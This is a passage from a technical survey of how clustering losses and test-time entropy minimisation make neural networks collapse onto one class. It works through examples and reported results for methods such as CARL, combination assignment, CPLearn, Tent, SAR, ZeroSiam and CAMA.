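Sampling the clusters evenly removes the reward for a constant output but doesn't change the clusters themselves. In the example, each of the nine isolated images would make up a tenth of the training data, and the network could do well by memorising them. If the encoder already gives all images the same features, refilling an empty cluster by splitting another produces labels that have nothing to do with the images.

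DeepCluster worked well in practice, and its clusters came to match the ImageNet classes more closely as training went on. But it has to process the whole dataset before each round of clustering, which took about a third of the training time. Online methods, which assign clusters batch by batch, avoid this step but need another way to prevent collapse.

### Raising the entropy of the average prediction

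A common choice for online methods is the balance term from mutual-information clustering, computed on each batch. Silva and Ramírez Rivera (2022), in *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters*, use it in a method called CARL. Their network compares each image with $K$ learned vectors, called prototypes, and outputs a probability for each. Two randomly altered views of the same image, such as different crops, produce the probability vectors $p_i$ and $p_i'$. For a batch of $B$ images, the loss is

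$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\,(p_i \cdot p_i') + \lambda\big(\log K - H(\bar p)\big)$$

The dot product $p_i \cdot p_i'$ equals 1 only if both views are assigned to the same prototype with full confidence, so this part is both a consistency term and a confidence penalty. The rest is the balance term, with weight $\lambda$.

Silva and Ramírez Rivera saw training collapse when they removed the balance term or set its weight below a certain threshold. This threshold must come from the weight's effect on the course of training, because collapse doesn't minimize the loss at any positive weight. A confident and balanced classifier has a loss of 0, while one that confidently puts every input in the same class has a loss of $\lambda\log K$, where $\lambda$ is the weight.

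A small calculation shows how. Suppose the network starts near the undecided constant, and the probabilities for image $i$ differ from $1/K$ by a small vector $\varepsilon_i$, the same for both views. With $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average of these vectors, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx \log K - K \times \text{average of } \|\varepsilon_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda K}{2}\,\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2$$

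If every image moves towards the same prototype, all the $\varepsilon_i$ equal $\bar\varepsilon$, and the loss changes by $K(\lambda/2 - 1)\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2$. The loss therefore falls when $\lambda$ is below 2 and rises when it is above 2. If different images move towards different prototypes and $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0, the loss falls for any $\lambda$. Both kinds of movement therefore reduce the loss when $\lambda$ is below 2, but moving every image towards the same prototype may be easier for a network, since it can shift all its outputs without learning anything about the images.

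The weights that Silva and Ramírez Rivera used are consistent with this account. On STL-10, an image dataset with ten classes, they lowered the weight from 2 to 1 over the first 100 epochs (passes through the data). On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, they lowered it from 4 to 1.5. They recommend lowering the weight because a large fixed weight also kept the encoder from learning complex features. The calculation applies only near the undecided constant, so it doesn't predict how low the weight can safely go once different images have different outputs.

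Batch size matters too. With 64 images per batch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 38.7% with 100 prototypes to 34.1% with 10,000. With 1,024 images, it hardly changed (41.3% to 40.7%). These figures come from a classifier trained with labels on the finished features. Silva and Ramírez Rivera suspect that small batches give a poor estimate of the entropy. Also, 64 confident predictions can cover at most 64 prototypes, so the entropy of their average can't exceed log 64, or 4.2, while the balance term pushes it toward log 10,000, or 9.2. The network can get closer to that value only by making less confident predictions.

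*ProtoGCD* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence that the weight of the balance term matters. It studies data in which some classes have labelled examples and others have none. On Herbarium19, a set of plant images with 683 classes, accuracy on the unlabelled images was 44.5% with the balance term, 36.2% with its weight reduced to 0.1, and 29.4% without it. The term helped even though it favours classes of equal size and the real classes are very uneven.

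Ma and colleagues also tested the balance term without pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions used as training targets. Pseudo-labels make predictions more confident, so they serve the same purpose as a confidence penalty. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, where 20 of the 100 classes had no labels.

| Pseudo-labels | Balance term | All classes | Classes without labels |
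|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.0 | 45.3 |
| Yes | No | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| No | Yes | 30.1 | 2.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 79.7 | 79.9 |

Training with the balance term alone did much worse than training with neither term. The balance term rewards the network for spreading its predictions over the classes, but it doesn't favor putting any particular image in any particular class.

### Forcing the clusters to be equal

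Other terms in the loss can outweigh a reward for balance, so some methods make balance a constraint instead. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi introduced this approach in 2019, and SwAV applied it to batches in 2020. Both treat assigning inputs to clusters as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to ship goods to destinations with fixed capacities. The inputs are the goods, and each of the $K$ clusters must receive exactly $1/K$ of them. The network then trains on the resulting assignments.

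The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds an approximate solution by rescaling a table of probabilities. It scales each column to the required total, then each row, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for clusters A and B, and another has 0.6 and 0.4, so both favour A. After rescaling, the first input has 0.71 for A and the second has 0.71 for B, so each cluster receives a total of 1.

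Requiring each cluster to receive an equal share of the total probability excludes the one-class constant, but not the undecided constant. If every input has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, rescaling turns them all into 0.5 and 0.5, which satisfies the constraint without separating anything. The constraint can also hold when assigning each input to its most probable cluster gives clusters of unequal size. Four inputs with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 for cluster A give it a total of 2, half of the four inputs, but three of them are more likely to belong to A than to B.

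Exact equality is also too strict for a single batch, as Mahon and Lukasiewicz point out. In a random batch of 256 images from ten equally common classes, each class has 25.6 images on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the constraint forces some images in nearly every batch into the wrong cluster.

### Balanced averages with every input in one cluster

Mahon and Lukasiewicz show the difference between soft and hard balance with two sets of predictions for four inputs and three clusters. The entropies in the table use natural logarithms, so the maximum is log 3, or 1.10.

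| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Input 2 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Input 3 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Input 4 | 0.49, 0.01, 0.50 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Entropy of the average probabilities | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Entropy of the hard cluster sizes | 1.04 | 0 |

Set 1 puts two inputs in one of the three clusters and one in each of the others. Set 2 puts every input in the first cluster. A balance term based on average probabilities still gives set 2 the better score, because its average is almost perfectly even.

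Training can reach something like set 2 without changing any input's most probable cluster. It only has to make each input's probabilities more equal, for example by shrinking all the logits. An input moves to a different cluster only when that cluster's probability becomes its largest, which the average doesn't measure.

### Penalising the size of hard clusters

Mahon and Lukasiewicz's own method, combination assignment, counts inputs instead of averaging probabilities. It processes each batch one assignment at a time. The cost of putting an input with features $z$ into cluster $k$ is

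$$d(z, \mu_k) - \log p(k) + \log(n_k + 1)$$

where $p(k)$ is the expected share of cluster $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of inputs from this batch that it already contains. At each step the method looks at all unassigned inputs and all clusters, and carries out the cheapest assignment.

In the following example, the encoder maps four inputs to the same features, at a squared distance of 0 from centre A and 1 from centre B. The two clusters have equal expected shares, so $-\log p(k)$ is the same for both and does not affect the comparison between them.

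| Input | Cost of A | Cost of B | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + log 1 = 0 | 1 + log 1 = 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 + log 2 = 0.69 | 1 + log 1 = 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 + log 3 = 1.10 | 1 + log 1 = 1 | B |
| 4 | 0 + log 3 = 1.10 | 1 + log 2 = 1.69 | A |

The third input goes to B because A has become too full, and the final split is three to one. Assigning each input to its nearest centre would have put all four in A with a loss of 0. With this split the loss is 1, and training pulls the third input's features towards B. If the four inputs differ, the encoder can learn to separate them.

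The penalty has a weight of 1 in this example. The algorithm uses plain squared distances, and its penalty weight is twice the assumed variance of the clusters. Mahon and Lukasiewicz set the variance to 100 in their experiments, for a weight of 200, and report very similar results over a wide range of values. With a weight of 200, the four inputs in the example would split two and two.

The logarithm comes from a probability calculation. If inputs fall into clusters at random, the probability of the cluster sizes $n_1, \dots, n_K$ in a batch of $N$ contains the factor $N!/(n_1! \cdots n_K!)$, which is largest for even sizes. Taking the negative logarithm gives a penalty of $\sum_k \log(n_k!)$, and adding one more input to cluster $k$ raises this by $\log(n_k+1)$. The argument is questionable because the factor counts how many labellings have the same sizes. With two equally likely clusters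 and four inputs, a two-to-two split has probability 6/16 and all four inputs fall in the first cluster with probability 1/16, but each individual labelling has probability 1/16, so a strict calculation for individual labellings would include no size penalty. The penalty is still a reasonable balance term, and Mahon and Lukasiewicz show that minimising it approximately maximises the entropy of the hard cluster sizes.

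The penalty affects the encoder only by influencing which cluster each input is assigned to. Once the method has assigned a batch, the encoder and the centres train on the distances alone. The loss can therefore reach 0 in a collapsed solution, where all the centres merge into one point and the encoder maps every input to it. The penalty can still distribute the inputs evenly among the merged centres, but the clusters are meaningless. The method has no guarantee against collapse, so the evidence for it is experimental.

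### How the methods compared

Mahon and Lukasiewicz tested combination assignment on four image datasets and on RealDisp, a set of accelerometer recordings of 17 people performing 33 activities. They compared it with four other methods, training each with the same small network, without altered views of the inputs, and with as many clusters as real classes. One of the four maximises the entropy of the average prediction, and another uses Sinkhorn–Knopp. A third minimises the sum of the squared average probabilities, which is lowest when the probabilities are equal. The last, concrete k-means, trains the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over five runs, after matching clusters to classes.

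| Dataset | Combination assignment | Sinkhorn–Knopp | Average entropy | Sum of squares | Concrete k-means | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 59.3 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| STL | 24.2 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| RealDisp | 57.0 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

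Without protection, the network put every input in the same cluster on every dataset. Combination assignment was the most accurate on all five, by a wide margin on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and RealDisp, but its accuracy on the two CIFAR sets was low. Mahon and Lukasiewicz didn't tune any of the methods, and they note that methods that use altered views or cluster the whole dataset at once do better.

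The competing methods may also have been capable of better results. When Mahon and Lukasiewicz changed the sum-of-squares method to minimise the variance directly, its accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.0% to 37.4% on FashionMNIST, but the changed version collapsed completely on CIFAR-100.

To measure collapse, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cluster sizes and the real class sizes. It is 0 when the sizes match. When everything is in one cluster, it is about 2.30 for ten equal classes and 4.61 for 100. Each cell in the next table gives the divergence first for hard assignments, then for average probabilities.

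| Dataset | Combination assignment | Sinkhorn–Knopp | Average entropy | Sum of squares | Concrete k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.56 / 0.00 | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.66 / 0.51 | 1.13 / 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 2.17 / 0.01 | 3.48 / 1.42 | 4.47 / 0.09 | 2.78 / 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 2.30 / 0.17 | 1.32 / 0.02 |
| STL | 0.09 / 0.08 | 2.31 / 0.00 | 2.25 / 0.92 | 2.25 / 0.18 | 1.17 / 0.02 |
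| RealDisp | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 1.69 / 0.08 | 2.05 / 0.00 | 1.65 / 0.02 |

The sum-of-squares method on FashionMNIST is the clearest case of hidden collapse. Its average probabilities were close to even, with a divergence of 0.17, but its hard assignments put nearly every image in one cluster. Sinkhorn–Knopp balanced its average probabilities almost perfectly on every dataset, but not its hard assignments. On STL, the divergence of its hard assignments was 2.31, which implies that nearly every image fell in one cluster. That is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 18.5%, since a classifier with a single cluster would score 10%.

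Combination assignment had the most even hard clusters throughout, although after training it ignores the size penalty and assigns each new input to the nearest centre. Its clusters on CIFAR-100 were still far from perfectly even. Their divergence from 100 equal classes was 0.83, which is as uneven as using about 44 clusters equally and leaving the rest empty.

The method can also target unequal clusters if $p(k)$ is set to their proportions. Mahon and Lukasiewicz tested this by removing increasing shares of some classes and giving the method the resulting proportions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 22% and 25%. They conclude that performance doesn't degrade, but accuracy on RealDisp fell from 57.5% at the mildest imbalance to 39.2% at the strongest. Someone without labels may also not know the proportions.

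Features can remain informative even when the clusters collapse. Mahon and Lukasiewicz also used labels to train classifiers on the features each encoder had learned. On FashionMNIST, the sum-of-squares method put all kinds of clothing together, but its encoder still distinguished between them. A linear classifier trained on its features reached 62.8%, and one that lets the ten nearest labelled images vote reached 78.5%.

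### Four kinds of collapse

*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, distinguishes four failures that can affect a trained encoder. These failures occur in the embeddings, the vectors that the method compares with its clusters.

| Kind of collapse | What happens |
|---|---|
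| Representation collapse | Every input gets the same embedding |
| Cluster collapse | The inputs use only some of the available clusters |
| Dimensional collapse | The embeddings vary in only some of the available directions |
| Intracluster collapse | Inputs in the same cluster get almost identical embeddings |

An encoder can avoid one kind of collapse and still have another. For example, an encoder that places four inputs at (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) separates them all but never uses the second dimension. Many methods avoid representation collapse with training tricks, such as comparing the network with a slowly updated copy of itself. Sansone and colleagues object that such tricks don't always come with general guarantees, and they propose CPLearn, a method that does.

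CPLearn compares each embedding with $c$ fixed vectors, called codes, whose entries are randomly chosen from −1 and 1. The codes play the part of cluster centres, but training can't move them, so they can't merge. A softmax turns the comparisons into a list of probabilities, $p_i$ for one view of input $i$ and $p'_i$ for the other view. With equal expected shares for all codes, the loss for $n$ inputs is

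$$L = -\beta \times \text{average of } (p_i \cdot \log p'_i) - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\log \bar p_j$$

The part with weight $\beta$ takes the logarithm of each probability separately and is the cross-entropy between the two views. It equals the entropy of $p_i$, which is a confidence penalty, plus the divergence between $p_i$ and $p'_i$, which is a consistency term. The rest is a balance term that has the same form as Zhang and Boykov's strong fairness and becomes infinite if any code goes unused.

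Sansone and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when both views of each input have the same probabilities, each input goes to a single code with almost full confidence, and each code receives $n/c$ inputs. These conditions exclude representation collapse and cluster collapse. The minimum loss is known in advance, so a training run that reaches it is known to have avoided both. If confidence can be complete, the minimum is $\log c$, which is 0.69 with two codes and $\beta = 1$. The undecided constant has a loss of 1.39, and the one-class constant has a loss of 9.2 if probabilities can't fall below $10^{-8}$, the limit used in the paper.

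For the guarantee against dimensional collapse, Sansone and colleagues also assume that there are as many codes as dimensions and that the codes are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). At the minimum, each embedding then points along its code, apart from a part that disappears as the number of codes grows. Without that part, the embeddings spread equally in all directions. Random codes are only approximately orthogonal. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random codes is typically about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle. Sansone and colleagues recommend using many more codes than dimensions, so the codes can't all be orthogonal.

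When the alignment is perfect, all inputs with the same code have the same embedding, which is called intracluster collapse. Using more codes reduces the damage because fewer inputs share each one.

These results apply at the global minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. The proof also assumes an encoder with unlimited capacity, which can give any input any output. The minimum requires $n$ to be a multiple of $c$, so a batch with fewer inputs than codes can't reach it. Sansone and colleagues support the theory with experiments on four image datasets, reporting that training was robust to the four failures.

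As with mutual information, reaching the best score doesn't make the clusters meaningful, because every equal division that keeps both views of each image together has the same loss. The division that training finds depends on the network's limits and on how the views are made. If the views differ in colour, for example, the consistency requirement discourages the network from sorting images by colour.

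## When does rewarding confidence cause collapse?

Rewarding confidence causes collapse when a model can become more confident by moving all its inputs towards one class, and nothing else in the training opposes this. The clearest case is test-time adaptation, which updates a working classifier on unlabelled inputs as they arrive by lowering the entropy of its predictions. This confidence penalty is the whole loss, with no consistency or balance term, so a classifier that assigns every input to the same class with full confidence minimises it.

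### From an extra term to the whole loss

Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation in 2004 for datasets in which only some examples have labels. Training lowers the cross-entropy on the labelled examples and the entropy of the predictions on the others. Lowering the entropy moves the decision boundary away from regions with many examples. Putting every example in one class would give a high cross-entropy on the labelled examples, so training discourages it.

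Dequan Wang and colleagues removed that safeguard in 2021 with a method called Tent. A classifier in use often meets inputs unlike its training data, such as photographs taken in fog or tissue slides from another hospital's scanner. Its operator may have no labels for them and no access to the original training data. Tent computes the average entropy of the predictions for each incoming batch, takes one training step to lower it, and goes on to the next batch. It changes only the normalisation layers, which standardise each feature $x$ to $\hat x$ and then output

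$$y = \gamma \hat x + \beta$$

Tent trains the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ and keeps all other weights fixed, including those of the final classifier. It relies on confident predictions being correct more often than unsure ones.

### How a shared bias drifts

With two classes, let $z$ be an input's logit for class A and $p = \sigma(z)$ its probability. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

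Training moves against the slope, so it pushes each logit away from 0 by $z\,p(1-p)$. If all inputs share a bias $b$, the push on $b$ is the average of these pushes.

Four inputs with logits 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −1 exert pushes on the bias of 0.210, 0.117, 0.117 and −0.197. These average +0.062, so the bias rises. The table shows the four inputs as the bias rises.

| Rise in the bias | Logits | Inputs in class A | Mean entropy | Average push |
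|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 3 | 0.568 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 1, 1, −0.5 | 3 | 0.524 | 0.113 |
| 1.5 | 3.5, 2, 2, 0.5 | 4 | 0.381 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 5, 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 4 | 0.168 | 0.111 |

At first, the last input pushes the bias down, but this push weakens as the input's logit approaches 0. Once the bias has risen by more than 1, this input is also in class A and pushes the bias up like the others. Entropy falls throughout, so the collapse can't be detected from the loss.

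The average push can favour the class with fewer inputs, because the push from each input depends on its confidence. It is strongest when the predicted class has a probability of about 0.82. For example, three inputs with logits of 0.2 and one with a logit of −1.5 give an average push of −0.019, towards the class with only one input.

A real network can also scale up its logits. If training multiplies all of them by a common scale, the push on that scale is the average of $z^2 p(1-p)$, which is never negative. For the original four inputs it is 0.184, three times the push on the bias. If the scale and the bias learn at the same rate, the input at −1 moves away from the boundary, and all four predictions keep their class and become more confident. If the last logit is −0.3 instead, scaling moves it down by 0.042 while the bias moves it up by 0.093, and it crosses the boundary. Whether confidence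 training collapses in this model depends on how close the outnumbered inputs are to the boundary.

*RDumb* (2023) reports similar behaviour in a model almost as small, with two input features, one normalisation layer and one output. Adapting it with Tent for 60,000 steps caused collapse in some cases but not others, and accuracy could rise before it collapsed. The model also predicted that the adapted weights would keep growing. In a real image network adapted with ETA, a method related to Tent, the weights kept growing in every layer long after accuracy had collapsed.

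For more than two classes, Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, derive the push on the logit of class $k$:

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\big(\log p_k + H\big)$$

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pushes are +0.168, −0.052 and −0.116. The most probable class always gets the largest upward push, whether or not it is correct.

### Collapse on corrupted images

The usual test is ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, ran Tent on images with Gaussian noise. The model worked well at severity 3, but at severity 5 it gradually came to predict the same class for all images, although they arrived in random order and belonged to many classes. The size of the gradient jumped as collapse began, then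 fell to almost 0. The fall fits the formula above, since $z\,p(1-p)$ vanishes for large logits. It also means that a collapsed model receives almost no gradient that could reverse the collapse.

Niu and colleagues identify three conditions that make adaptation unreliable: a mixture of different kinds of damage, very small batches, and an uneven or changing mix of classes. Batch normalisation causes part of the problem because it standardises features with the mean and variance of the current batch, which are poor estimates if the batch is small or contains mostly one class. Layers that standardise each image separately were more stable, but the collapse at severity 5 happened in a network with such layers.

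*REALM* (2023) also reports that Tent and a related method, MEMO, ended up assigning every input to the same class when they adapted to one input at a time. It identifies noisy inputs as a main cause, and high learning rates and mixed types of damage as other possible causes.

Tent can improve a model's accuracy on one kind of image damage and sharply reduce it on another. Kang and Guo tested it on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class. On CIFAR-10-C, a ten-class counterpart of ImageNet-C, Tent raised average accuracy on weather effects from 76.5% to 84.8% but lowered it on noise from 44.7% to 24.0%.

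### Skewed predictions before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a skew in the model's predictions that exists before adaptation, which they call prediction bias. They trained a network to recognise tumours in breast tissue from one hospital and adapted it to slides from others. In this experiment and another on ImageNet-C, they measured how often the model predicted a given class before and after entropy minimisation.

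| Change in the inputs | Class | True share (%) | Predicted before (%) | Predicted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Nielen and colleagues attribute the skew to the geometry of the features. The new scanner or the fog shifts the features, while the classifier's boundary stays where it was. At hospital 5, more than half of the tumour slides had crossed to the normal side before any adaptation. Entropy minimisation then tightens the existing groups, which pulls the misplaced tumour slides further into the normal group.

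They conclude that entropy minimisation amplifies prediction bias. That describes both collapses, but at hospital 4 entropy minimisation reduced the over-predicted class's share of predictions from 62.8% to 52.4%, almost its true share. The two-class formula allows for both outcomes, because a smaller class can gain if the predictions on its inputs are confident enough. A strong skew seems to be a warning sign of collapse, while a mild one may correct itself, but four cases are too few to tell where the dividing line falls.

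Better evidence for the role of the skew comes from correcting it. Nielen and colleagues divide each input's entropy by a running estimate of how often the model predicts that input's class:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{H(p_i)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $K$ the number of classes, $\hat y_i$ the predicted class of input $i$ and $\hat P$ the estimated share of that class. In the four-input example, class A has a share of 0.75 and class B a share of 0.25, so the weights are 0.67 and 2. The average push changes from +0.062 to −0.024, and the bias falls. When it has fallen by 0.5, the two middle inputs reach the boundary. If they cross it, class B becomes the larger class and the push reverses. The bias then stays near that point, and neither class absorbs all four inputs.

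On the tissue slides, a network was trained on each hospital in turn, adapted to each of the others, and tested on slides kept out of the adaptation. Average accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the reweighted loss. Despite its small average gain, Tent fell to about 50%, which is chance, on many pairs of hospitals, while the reweighted loss never did.

### When features become too similar

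Kang and Guo studied the same failure in CLIP and six models of the same type. Image damage moves the features of different images closer together. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity between two images' features was 0.79, and Gaussian noise raised it to 0.92. Kang and Guo connect this compression to collapse in two propositions.

The first concerns the model before adaptation. Suppose all image features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction. Let $k^*$ be the class whose text feature is closest to that direction, $\rho$ its lead over the next class, and $\tau$ the temperature, a constant that divides the similarities before the softmax. If $\rho$ is larger than $2\varepsilon$, every image has $k^*$ as its most probable class, and the average probability of $k^*$ satisfies

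$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge 1 - (K-1)\,e^{-(\rho - 2\varepsilon)/\tau}$$

For example, with ten classes, $\rho = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the average is at least 0.55. Moving the features closer together raises the bound.

The other proposition covers adaptation. If every image in a batch has $k^*$ as its most probable class and the mean entropy is $L$, then

$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge e^{-L}$$

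A prediction's entropy $H$ is at least $-\log$ of its largest probability, so the largest probability is at least $e^{-H}$, and averaging over the batch preserves the inequality. The average probability of $k^*$ is therefore at least 0.5 when the mean entropy is 0.693, at least 0.905 when it is 0.1, and at least 0.990 when it is 0.01. This bound approaches 1 as the mean entropy approaches zero, so lowering the loss collapses the classifier onto $k^*$.

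Both results apply only when every image already has the same leading class, which happens late in the collapse. On the kinds of damage where Tent made CLIP collapse, CLIP was still 43.7% accurate before adaptation, while a model with the same leading class for every image would score 10%. The propositions therefore show why entropy minimisation can't rescue a batch that has reached this stage, but they don't prove that a moderately skewed batch will reach it.

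The evidence for that step is experimental. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models, where collapse means that one class receives more than half of all predictions. In those six, the most frequently predicted class received between 61% and 96% of predictions on average, depending on the model, although its true share was 10%. The features also became even more similar during adaptation.

### Discarding uncertain inputs

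The most common remedy assumes that uncertain inputs cause collapse. Niu and colleagues found that some inputs produce very large gradients, and that filtering out high-entropy inputs removes some of these. Their method, SAR, therefore trains only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, typically $0.4 \log K$. With 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76, which still admits a prediction spread evenly over 15 classes. SAR also favours weights for which small changes hardly affect the entropy, so that the remaining large gradients do less harm. If the running average of the entropy still falls very low, SAR restores the original weights. The follow-up paper *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) keeps the threshold and adds two terms that regularise the features.

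Filtering often helps. In *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), five image models averaged 29.9% accuracy on a mixture of all 15 kinds of damage without adaptation, 14.3% with Tent and 39.5% with SAR. But a constant one-class output still has the lowest possible loss on the remaining inputs, and a collapsed model's predictions easily pass the filter because they are all confident. For ConvNeXt-CLIP, one of the models that Kang and Guo tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 64.2% without adaptation, 41.5% with Tent and only 11.9% with SAR.

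The assumption about uncertain inputs is also doubtful. Nielen and colleagues cite a finding by Ori Press and colleagues (2024) that high-entropy inputs are not always harmful, and add that discarding inputs is wasteful where data are scarce, as in medicine. In the two-class model, a filter can even remove the inputs that resist collapse. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 in the four-input example. The two inputs at 0.5 drop out, and the average push of the other two is only 0.007. But after the bias has risen by about 0.1, the input at −1 becomes too uncertain and also drops out, leaving only the input at 2 to push. Once the bias has risen by about 0.4, the two inputs at 0.5 are confident enough to return, and they push in the same direction as the input at 2.

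Confident inputs can also do harm, because an entropy threshold cannot reject errors that the model makes with confidence. Chen and colleagues adapted each model one image at a time, using only images it had originally misclassified, and then tested it on all images. Without adaptation, the five models averaged 29.0% accuracy. Tent lowered this to 21.7%, and SAR raised it to 33.8%. DeYO, which filters by entropy and also checks whether a prediction depends on the shapes in the image, averaged 29.8% but reduced accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and image damage.

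### Two branches with different outputs

Chen and colleagues leave the inputs alone and change the network. ZeroSiam computes an image's features once and then makes two predictions from them. The target branch feeds the features straight into the classifier and gives $p^r$. The online branch first passes them through a small extra linear layer, which initially changes nothing, and gives $p^o$. The loss is

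$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions and added up. Training treats $p^r$ as a fixed number in this loss, so it can reduce $D$ only by changing $p^o$.

The idea is that a simple layer learns simple shortcuts first, such as inflating all the logits or favouring one class. The online branch then moves away from the target branch. This increases $D$, which limits the shortcut. Consistent with this, the extra layer changed faster when the classes arrived in a more uneven order.

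When all images of a class arrived together, the five models averaged 29.0% accuracy without adaptation, 30.9% with Tent, 38.8% with SAR and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. On the images that the models had misclassified, ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, far above every filter. On one model, accuracy was 47.3% with Tent, 60.7% with a random extra layer that training never changed, and 64.1% with the trained layer, so much of the benefit comes from having two different branches. Chen and colleagues also adapted the language model Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems by lowering the entropy of the first eight tokens of its answers. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 24.6% to 25.4% with Tent and to 28.6% with ZeroSiam.

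Chen and colleagues say that the design inherently rules out collapsed solutions, but the loss still allows them. If both branches assign every image to the same class with full confidence, the entropy and the divergence are both 0, so this constant output minimizes the loss. Their proof that the entropy stays above a positive minimum assumes that the target branch hasn't collapsed and that the divergence has a large enough weight, while the main experiments fix the weight at 1. ZeroSiam seems to make collapse much harder to reach, rather than impossible.

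### Aligning the average prediction

CAMA, the method of Kang and Guo, adds the balance term that entropy minimisation lacks:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the batch's average prediction and $\pi$ is an estimate of the real class proportions. If $\pi$ gives every class equal weight, this is the weighted sum of mean entropy and balance from the earlier example with four inputs and two classes. Kang and Guo prove the corresponding result for any $\pi$ that gives every class some weight. The best constant output puts all probability on one class when $\lambda$ is below 1, while a single output that gives every class some probability is best when $\lambda$ is above 1.

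This rules out assigning every image to the same class, which they describe as a guarantee against collapse. But the solution it favours in that setting is also a constant output and just as uninformative. The method is useful because real predictions differ between images, and the loss then rewards confident predictions spread over several classes.

CAMA has to estimate $\pi$ without labels. Averaging the model's predictions would build the skew into the target, and doing this on CIFAR-10-C lowered CAMA's accuracy from 79.5% to 68.0%. CAMA instead uses how the model ranks the classes for images in the first few batches, then moves the estimate strongly towards equal shares. With ten or more classes, the largest share in $\pi$ can exceed the smallest by at most about 17%. The estimate worked as well as the true proportions on the benchmarks, but the true proportions on CIFAR-10-C were equal,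 so an almost even target was certain to be close to them.

CAMA avoided every collapse that Kang and Guo saw with Tent and was the most accurate method in 20 of 21 model-benchmark combinations. Balance alone wouldn't have achieved this, since with only the alignment term, accuracy fell to 65.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.9% to 16.4% on ImageNet-C, well below the unadapted model's 24.5%.

The four remedies depend on different assumptions.

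| Remedy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding uncertain inputs (SAR) | Uncertain inputs do most of the harm | Confident predictions are wrong, or the rarer predictions are also the uncertain ones |
| Asymmetric branches (ZeroSiam) | The extra layer takes up shortcuts before the rest of the network does | Both branches reach the same one-class constant |
| Reweighting predicted classes (Nielen and colleagues) | Recent predictions give a good estimate of the skew, and equal influence for each class is appropriate | Inputs arrive class by class, or batches are tiny compared with the number of classes |
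| Aligning the average prediction (CAMA) | Each batch resembles the whole stream, and the target proportions are roughly right | Inputs arrive class by class and the method has no store of earlier inputs |

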